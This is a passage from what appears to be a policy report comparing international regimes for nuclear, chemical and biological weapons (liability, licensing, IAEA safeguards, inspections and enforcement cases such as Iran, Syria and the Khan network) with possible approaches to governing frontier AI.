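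Penalising people for catastrophes can also be unfair. Hamabe asks in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. After a disaster, a warning that managers ignored can look obvious even if it was one of hundreds. Fear of prosecution may also lead employees to stop writing down their concerns.

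Legislators could avoid much of this by punishing managers for breaking a clear rule, whether or not a disaster follows. A manager who knowingly skipped a required test or lied to an inspector could go to prison without prosecutors having to prove that a catastrophe was foreseeable. Such cases would also come to court sooner. As with Clearview's directors, the threat of prison would still depend on where the manager lives and travels.

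### Licences before deployment

Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a model unless it can show the regulator that the model is safe enough. The test would be the same for a company worth $100 billion and one worth $1 trillion.

Weil objects that regulators understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that no list of rules would make a very capable system safe. Rules also give a company little reason to look for better methods once it has met them. He says strict regulation has almost entirely stifled the development of American nuclear power, even though nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal or gas plants.

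Instead of writing a complete list of rules, however, a licensing authority can require the developer to make the case that its model is safe, and refuse permission if outside experts find the case unconvincing. If nobody knows how to make that case for the most powerful models, the authority would have to refuse all of them. If those models were in fact safe, the public would lose a great deal in the meantime, including new medicines.

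Fukushima also shows that licensing does not guarantee safety. Japan licensed its reactors long before 2011, but the agency that supervised them belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A useful precaution was available, since the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, survived the tsunami largely because its owner had built it on higher ground.

Japan created an independent regulator in 2012 and made older reactors meet the new safety standards. By September 2023 only 12 reactors were running, compared with 54 before the accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that 17 had received the necessary permissions by then. The regulator has been able to keep an entire industry's plants closed until they met its standards, which required large imports of fossil fuel. It still depends partly on the companies' own information, and Guava News links to a March 2026 opinion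 piece calling for tougher rules after data was falsified at the Hamaoka plant.

Officials would have to act before an AI system caused human extinction, because no one would be left afterwards to award or receive damages. Trout notes that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof against such a risk. The fee he proposes could still discourage developers from taking it, because they would pay before training, but officials would first have to put a price on human extinction. A licensing authority could refuse permission without setting a price.

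## The nuclear non-proliferation regime

A licensing authority can restrain companies, but if its own government secretly wants nuclear weapons, neither the authority nor the country's courts are likely to stop it. Most countries have therefore joined a treaty that forbids them to build such weapons and lets foreign inspectors check. The non-proliferation regime also includes shared export rules and a route to international sanctions. Countries still rely on their own laws to license reactors, prosecute smugglers and decide who pays for an accident.

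### The treaty's bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to build or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In exchange, they kept the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and members that had the technology promised to share it.

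The bargain is unequal, and the five nuclear-weapon states are still far from disarming. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors check only particular material, facilities and items in those three countries. They check selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states under voluntary agreements, which let the government withdraw material from inspection. Any member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

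### Counting uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, which are part of a system called safeguards. For a member without nuclear weapons, the system resembles a financial audit:

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and sends the IAEA the design of each plant.
2. Plant operators measure the material they receive, process and ship, and the government reports the totals.
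3. Inspectors compare the records with what they find and take samples. They leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. The IAEA calculates whether anything is missing.

The calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because nobody can measure large amounts of powder and liquid perfectly. Inspectors therefore look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for waste. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it depends on the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction and makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains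 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Inspectors also have to discover a loss in time for other governments to respond. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Starting with pure compounds of these metals would take 1 to 3 weeks, and starting with low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. Inspectors check a material more often if a state could use it sooner.

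*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. At a large plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors cannot rely on the annual accounts alone at such plants, so cameras, seals and frequent checks matter more.

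### Iraq's hidden programme

An audit of declared material can miss a plant that the government never declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to search anywhere in the country. They discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha near the ones they had been visiting.

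The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform called Programme 93+2, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must also report on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, because enrichment releases tiny particles that are hard to clean away.

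The protocol is voluntary, and by June 2025 only 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force, according to the IAEA. Even with a protocol, verification can take time. In 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states that had both full safeguards and a protocol.

Inspectors later assessed Iraq's nuclear programme correctly, but their finding did not prevent a war. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own searches found no revived programme either.

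### Export rules and the Security Council

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on lists of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them, and each member applies the lists through its own export law. This makes it harder for a buyer to find an exporter with weaker rules. But these guidelines are not legally binding, and in 2008 the group made an exception for India, although India still refuses full inspections.

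If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's 35-nation board can report it to the Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto such an order. The board also has a lot of discretion, because governments have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* notes that the term appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements.

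### North Korea's withdrawal

Inspectors detected a problem in North Korea early, but other governments could not stop its nuclear programme. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

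North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. By 2017 it had carried out six tests. In 2025 the research institute SIPRI estimated that it had about 50 warheads.

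The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006. The sanctions have made its nuclear programme more expensive without ending it, and China and Russia have not always wanted to enforce them. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored violations.

### Inspecting Iran under attack

Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in a 2015 agreement with six world powers. In return, the Security Council promised to end its earlier sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps (resolution reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons.

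On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The attacks also ended the inspections that had tracked Iran's uranium.

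Just before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the IAEA states that it no longer knows how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the enriched uranium. In *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the Arms Control Association considers it likely that the 60 per cent uranium survived the June strikes.

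Iran may also have an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. In June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is.

Attempts to resume inspections have repeatedly failed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming them. By November the earlier UN sanctions were back in force, as the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) notes. That month the IAEA's board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. By February 2026 inspectors had reached nearly all the undamaged sites at least once, according to Newsday, but new American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped their work again.

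Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and that the IAEA expected to resume inspections. But in the quarter before the November board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

Iran argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran also worries about leaks of confidential information. This fear is reasonable, since an inspector's record of where the uranium is would help anyone who wanted to bomb it. Iran's ambassador said that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*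 (2026) by Press TV, the state broadcaster.

The IAEA has the stronger legal case. Its head told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The agency insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran could still leave the treaty. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that lawmakers were pushing a withdrawal bill in September. By late November they were ready to pass one quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Парламентская газета.

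War has disrupted inspections in Ukraine too, even though its government cooperates. The European Union told the IAEA's board that inspectors could not verify some of Ukraine's declared material but had found no sign of a weapons programme.

### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the fear that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

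Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the NPT. Countries that did not want a bomb had little reason to stay out of the treaty, so comparing members with non-members would exaggerate its effect. American pressure also mattered. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan when they explored building weapons in the 1970s. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from even starting a programme.

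In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for differences between countries that joined the treaty and those that did not, and found that joining still made a country less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty and American pressure are compatible explanations, because sanctions are easier to justify and coordinate when a country has broken a rule it accepted. But without American pressure, the treaty might have achieved much less.

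### The Khan network

Private suppliers could still help a country build a bomb by exploiting differences between national export laws. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges. He took designs home to Pakistan, where he led the country's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served him with a summons. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

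The network planned to supply Libya with a complete enrichment plant. It divided the work between countries so that few suppliers handled anything obviously part of a bomb programme.

| Country | Part in the network | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan's laboratory supplied designs and used centrifuges | Khan confessed in 2004, received a pardon and spent five years under house arrest |
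| Malaysia | A factory made thousands of centrifuge parts | Police found that the company had broken no law; the government held one middleman without trial until 2008 |
| United Arab Emirates | Traders in Dubai collected goods and shipped them on | The country passed an export-control law in 2007 |
| Turkey | Workshops supplied motors and electronics | No known prison sentence |
| South Africa | A company built pipework for moving uranium gas through the centrifuges | Two men received suspended sentences |
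| Switzerland | A father and two sons supplied expertise and equipment | A court convicted them in 2012, but none returned to prison |
| Germany | A German engineer, Gotthard Lerch, helped organise the supply | A court sentenced him to five and a half years in 2008 |

This scheme exploited differences between countries' export laws. A Malaysian company could make parts that a German one would have needed a licence to export, and a trader in Dubai could hide their destination. Intelligence work, rather than ordinary customs checks, ended the scheme. In October 2003, American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy for a search. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

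### A resolution that requires national laws

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials through accounting, physical security, border checks and export laws. Countries could not opt out, because the Council used its power to issue binding orders. Some governments objected that the Council's 15 members were writing law for the whole world.

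UN Security Council Resolution 1540 uses international law to fill gaps between national laws, while leaving each country to write and enforce its own. Its weakness is that it requires "appropriate effective" measures without defining them. A committee collects reports and arranges help, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish a government that does nothing. Malaysia took six years after the resolution to pass a comprehensive export-control law.

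In July 2025 Malaysia used that law to require permits for exporting advanced American AI chips. Resolution 1540 does not cover AI chips, so it did not oblige Malaysia to do this, and other countries can leave the same trade unregulated.

### Are AI chips like uranium?

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like the IAEA. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) supports part of the comparison, concluding that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become no harder than problems nuclear arms control has already managed. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejects the comparison. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) objects to non-proliferation as a goal for AI, arguing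 that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and concentrating AI in a few hands creates single points of failure.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make, and a few companies control production of the best chips. An inspector could count the chips. Training a model in three months with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed.

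However, the physics of plutonium does not change, while AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run that needed 32,000 chips would need only 4,000 of the same chips two years later. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its "significant quantity" and inspect many more places each time.

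Large data centres are probably easier to find than enrichment plants, one of which Iran built inside a mountain. A data centre with 32,000 H100s would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which requires a substantial grid connection and cooling equipment. But inspectors can learn what an enrichment plant has been doing from uranium particles, and chips carry no similar trace of what they have computed. Inspectors would therefore need access to records or special monitoring tools. Baker calls for developing methods that can check the chips without exposing a company's secrets.

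The nuclear comparison is weakest once a developer has trained a model. The IAEA can detect the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium because the material is missing from the owner's stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A thief could also run the copy on a few rented servers, while turning uranium into a bomb takes a specialised factory. A chip-counting agency, like the American export controls, would therefore be of little use after a leak or an open-weight release.

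Civilian use is also harder to separate from dangerous use with AI than with nuclear technology. The reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, far below weapons grade, and inspectors can measure the difference. No similar measurement exists for an AI model, because the same skill lets it repair or exploit a security flaw. The NPT could offer countries nuclear electricity without weapons. An AI treaty might similarly offer access to safe models, but countries may not want to depend on a foreign company for something so useful.

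Governments ran nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies build most frontier models. This may make AI easier to control, since a government has less reason to lie to inspectors about a company than about its own secret weapons. Governments could also regulate AI companies with ordinary licences and penalties, as they are expected to do with private suppliers under Resolution 1540. But companies would fear that inspectors might pass their designs to competitors, and a government that uses the same models in its armed forces may protect them as military secrets.

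Copying the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states would also leave out the countries that matter most for AI. The treaty puts its strictest duties on countries without nuclear weapons and exempts the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, from compulsory inspections. Arms-control treaties between the nuclear powers may be a better model. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

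## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but the conventions on chemical and biological weapons ban those weapons for every member. Both conventions have to deal with materials and equipment that ordinary companies use every day, as an AI treaty would. They differ mainly in verification, since only the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate.

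### Which chemicals the ban covers

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Members promise never to make, hold or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical unless a member holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a type and quantity suited to that purpose. Under this rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, a member may keep chlorine to treat water but not to fill bombs.

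Because the ban defines weapons by purpose, it also covers newly invented poisons. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It generated 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and many that no government had ever listed. Making any of these as a weapon would still violate the ban.

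But inspectors cannot check everyone's purposes, so the convention also sorts particular chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The rules are stricter for chemicals that are more useful as weapons and less useful in industry.

| Group | Examples | Ordinary uses | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none beyond research | No country may hold more than one tonne in total |
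| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Sites above set amounts declare their work; 48 hours' notice of inspection |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and pesticides | Sites making more than 30 tonnes a year declare it; 120 hours' notice |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial compounds | Very wide | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year generally declare it; 120 hours' notice |

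### Declarations and routine inspections

Each government collects information from its own industry and sends it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Britain, for example, gathers declarations from companies, universities and government bodies, and must send the previous year's figures within 90 days, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Inspectors then visit some sites to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there.

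International inspectors watched governments destroy their chemical weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The United States destroyed the last of this stockpile in Kentucky in July 2023, more than 11 years after the final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated so many declared weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

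The agency did this cheaply. OPCW (2025) set spending for 2026 at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and approved 210 industry inspections. It also called on 32 members to pay overdue contributions. The Indian delegation, in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), urged a return to 241 inspections a year, the usual number before the coronavirus pandemic, and the budget provides for that in 2027.

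Nearly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, so at 210 inspections a year the average site would be inspected about once every 24 years. Inspectors visit riskier sites more often, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year of its Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants, however many it has. Routine inspection is therefore only a modest deterrent for most of the industry.

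### The duty to pass criminal laws

A treaty binds governments, but a government usually cannot imprison someone for breaking a treaty unless its own law makes the act a crime. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires every member to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids governments to do. The law must also let a member prosecute its own citizens for making chemical weapons abroad.

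In March 1995 the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. The group had made the sarin at its own compound. Japan had no law specifically against making or possessing sarin until parliament passed one the month after the attack.

In 2003 only about a third of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members reported laws covering all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). OPCW (2021) counted 118 members with all the basic measures. By July 2025 the figure was 130, or 67 per cent, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had some of the measures, and 27 had reported none. These figures rely on governments' own reports, and only 9 of those 27 had answered the OPCW's latest request for information.

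Members have made progress in passing national laws, though slowly. The OPCW helps by reviewing draft laws and pairing experienced governments with others that need advice, but it cannot pass a law for a country. It also doesn't know how often members enforce the laws they have. In one example of enforcement, a court in Antwerp, Belgium, convicted three companies in 2019 of sending chemicals to Syria without the required licences. The shipments included 168 tonnes of isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin.

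Prosecutors can also apply national laws too broadly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had put chemicals on a door handle, a car and a mailbox used by her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn. Prosecutors had charged her under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the court doubted that Congress had meant to treat such an ordinary crime as chemical warfare.

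### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war, an international operation removed this stockpile in 2014, keeping it out of the fighting, and other countries destroyed it. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

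But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The investigators found that Syria's attacks killed or injured thousands, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

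OPCW members responded in 2018 by giving the agency its own team to identify attackers. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, sets out what followed:

1. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017.
2. That July the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and correct its original declaration. Syria did neither.
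3. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office in the agency's governing bodies.

Newsday reports that the OPCW had never before punished a member in this way. The penalty was mild, since Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. The Security Council had threatened stronger measures in 2013, but Russia and China vetoed proposed sanctions in 2017. The United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions, and the United States bombed Syrian sites in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. None of this made the Syrian government reveal the rest of its programme.

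Access improved only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors visit sites, interview former weapons experts and copy documents. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. More than 100 places besides the 26 declared sites may have been involved in the programme, and inspectors had visited just over 20 places by May 2026. At one location, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared before inspectors arrived.

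Syria corrected its declaration in June, and the council restored its rights in July, although 19 of the 26 problems the agency had raised since 2014 were still unresolved. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The agency's verification worked better than its penalties. The agency had correctly concluded for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and its records gave inspectors a list of questions to pursue as soon as a cooperative government took over. But Syria, which had an ally with a veto on the UN Security Council, had been able to obstruct it for more than a decade.

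### Novichok and the unused challenge inspection

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest in the world. Less than six months later, somebody put a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal, his daughter and a police officer survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman whose partner had found a discarded perfume bottle containing the nerve agent, died in July 2018.

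British scientists identified the poison used on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. OPCW laboratories confirmed the finding, but the agency did not say who was responsible. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, but Russia denied involvement and does not extradite its citizens. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack. Laboratories also found a Novichok in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who fell ill on a flight in August 2020, and Russia again denied involvement.

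More than 20 countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions over both that attack and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. In 2023 Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a vote of member states. These penalties were significant, but those imposed after Salisbury did not prevent the attack on Navalny, and Russia has never declared a Novichok programme.

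A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that country's territory, declared or not. The executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The accused country cannot refuse the inspectors entry, but it can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms they see. It can also keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

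No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. To request one after the Salisbury poisoning, Britain would have needed to know which Russian laboratory to name, and the staff could have spent four and a half days cleaning it before inspectors entered. If the inspectors had found nothing, Russia would have used their report as proof of innocence. An accused country may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military sites. In 2021, 45 countries instead used a milder procedure to send Russia formal questions about the poisoning of Navalny, and Russia answered with questions of its own.

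Challenge inspections might still deter some governments, but the effect is impossible to measure and probably weakens each time a serious case passes without one.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The older Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). Its ban uses the same general purpose criterion, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Article IV requires members to prohibit biological weapons within their territory. The United States did not pass a criminal law for this purpose until 1990.

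Governments left inspections out of the biological weapons ban partly because the Soviet Union opposed them and partly because they seemed to be giving up little of military value. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs unreliable on the battlefield and thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because it expected quicker agreement on them than on chemical weapons, which armies still valued.

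A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council. Russia did this in 2022, when it accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. It offered no convincing evidence, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but has no power to search for secret production.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also promise to exchange information about their laboratories each year, although many do not. A support unit in Geneva collects the reports and organises meetings. It opened with three staff, and members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth, whereas the OPCW, which oversees the chemical convention, has about 500.

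### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the convention's official documents, was expanding its biological weapons programme as the treaty came into force. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which appeared to make medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

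In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues could interview survivors and map the cases only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

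In 1989, a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain, and Western governments learned how large the programme was. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for 14 years without any penalty under it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits ended within a few years, and foreign experts never gained access to the main military sites.

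### The failed protocol of 2001

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The draft had grown to about 210 pages by 2001. It would have created an organisation like the OPCW, required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and allowed routine visits and investigations of suspected cheating.

The United States rejected the draft that July. Its negotiator argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. American drug companies had also resisted routine visits. Other countries still disagreed about parts of the text, especially export controls, so American support would not have guaranteed success. The negotiations stopped after the rejection, and governments have not seriously attempted a binding verification agreement since.

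Supporters of the protocol suspected that the United States also wanted to keep its own research private. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects. In one, a Pentagon agency had used ordinary commercial equipment to build a small plant in Nevada that could have produced anthrax, though the staff made only harmless bacteria. The project cost about $1.6 million and was meant to test whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention.

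### Can inspectors verify biology?

The Nevada plant supports the main argument against verification, which is that a dangerous facility can be small, cheap and similar to a legal one. Inspectors cannot account for germs the way the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for plutonium, because a technician can grow a large batch from a single vial and later destroy it with heat or bleach. The same fermenter can switch from making a vaccine to making a weapon within days. Critics add that visits that find nothing may create false confidence.

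However, a military programme needs more than a fermenter, because it also has to test its weapons, load them into bombs or sprayers, and store them. American and British experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 saw chambers for testing explosives and heard a scientist mention work on smallpox, even though their hosts tried to mislead them.

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that, and inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq had denied having a biological weapons programme, but admitted it in July 1995 when inspectors confronted it with the figures. The inspectors had unusually broad powers because Iraq had lost the war, so an ordinary inspectorate would find such work harder.

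These cases suggest that inspections could make a large state programme riskier and more expensive to hide, but would do much less against a few people in a rented room or a scientist in a legal laboratory. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Treaty inspectors would have found a scientist authorised to work with anthrax. Preventing such an attack depends more on national rules about who may handle dangerous material and on colleagues who notice something wrong.

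### The talks in late 2026

Since 2022 a working group has been negotiating ways to strengthen the biological convention. Its final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all members will consider its recommendations in 2027. By 18 August delegates had agreed on 90.6 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). However, any delegation can reopen the agreed parts if the whole package fails, and every country has to accept the result. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions.

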